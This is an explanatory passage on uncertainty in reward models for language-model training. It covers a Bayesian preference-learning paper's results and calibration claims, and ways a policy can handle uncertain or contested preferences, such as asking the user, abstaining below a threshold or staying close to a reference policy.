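*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) gives each response two outputs, a utility and an amount of evidence. The difference between two responses' utilities determines the win probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The evidence determines the concentration of a Beta distribution over this probability. For a win probability of 80%, the standard deviation is 0.16 at a concentration of 5 and 0.04 at a concentration of 100.

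At test time, a user supplies example comparisons and the model adapts without retraining. Accuracy on a safety dataset rose from 68.9% with one example to 89.4% with 32. When the researchers reversed all the labels, so that the harmful response counted as better, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 88.4%, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model got 12.8%. On RM-Bench, the new model averaged 69.1% with 32 examples, slightly below the ordinary model's 70.2%, so its benefit is mainly that it can adapt.

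The stated concentration also rose with the number of examples, but this is weaker evidence of calibration than it may seem. The training objective relaxes its penalty on confidence as examples are added, which causes some of the increase. The probability of a single verdict also depends only on the mean of the Beta distribution, so one verdict per pair can't directly show how concentrated the distribution should be. A better test would check whether the predicted win probabilities are closer to the true ones when the concentration is high.

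### What a policy should do

If judges disagree because they want different things, collecting more votes only measures the split more precisely. An assistant can ask the user which kind of answer they want, or cover both, as a search engine can for the query "mercury". A variance penalty could do harm here. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues (2025) that trains an ensemble to match the split among annotators. Its members disagree about contested questions by design, so penalizing variance would steer the policy away from any answer that divides people.

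When data are thin, the remedy is to collect more labels, starting with comparisons where the answer would change a decision. If no more labels are available, a system can abstain when the chance that its answer is good falls below a threshold, the same kind used to decide where a list of search results should end. A 56% chance is enough if a bad answer does as much harm as a good one does good. If a bad answer does three times as much harm, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, so 56% is too low.

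For responses far from the training data, both the score and the stated confidence may be wrong, so the policy should stay near the reference policy until judges have rated responses of that kind. Agreement within an ensemble of reward models is not enough reason to relax the KL penalty, because the models may share the same error.

To reduce uncertainty about how much better one response is than another, developers need judgements of preference strength or choices between gambles. Until they have these, they can hedge by preferring policies that do well on every plausible scale. In the running example, that means always giving B instead of mixing C with A.

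Whether an adjustment for uncertainty raises or lowers a score can also depend on who will see the response. *RewardUQ* lists methods that add a bonus for uncertainty to decide what to explore, and others that subtract a penalty to restrain the policy. A response with a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 could reasonably count as a 3 if it would go to a labeller, and as a 1 if it would go to a user.
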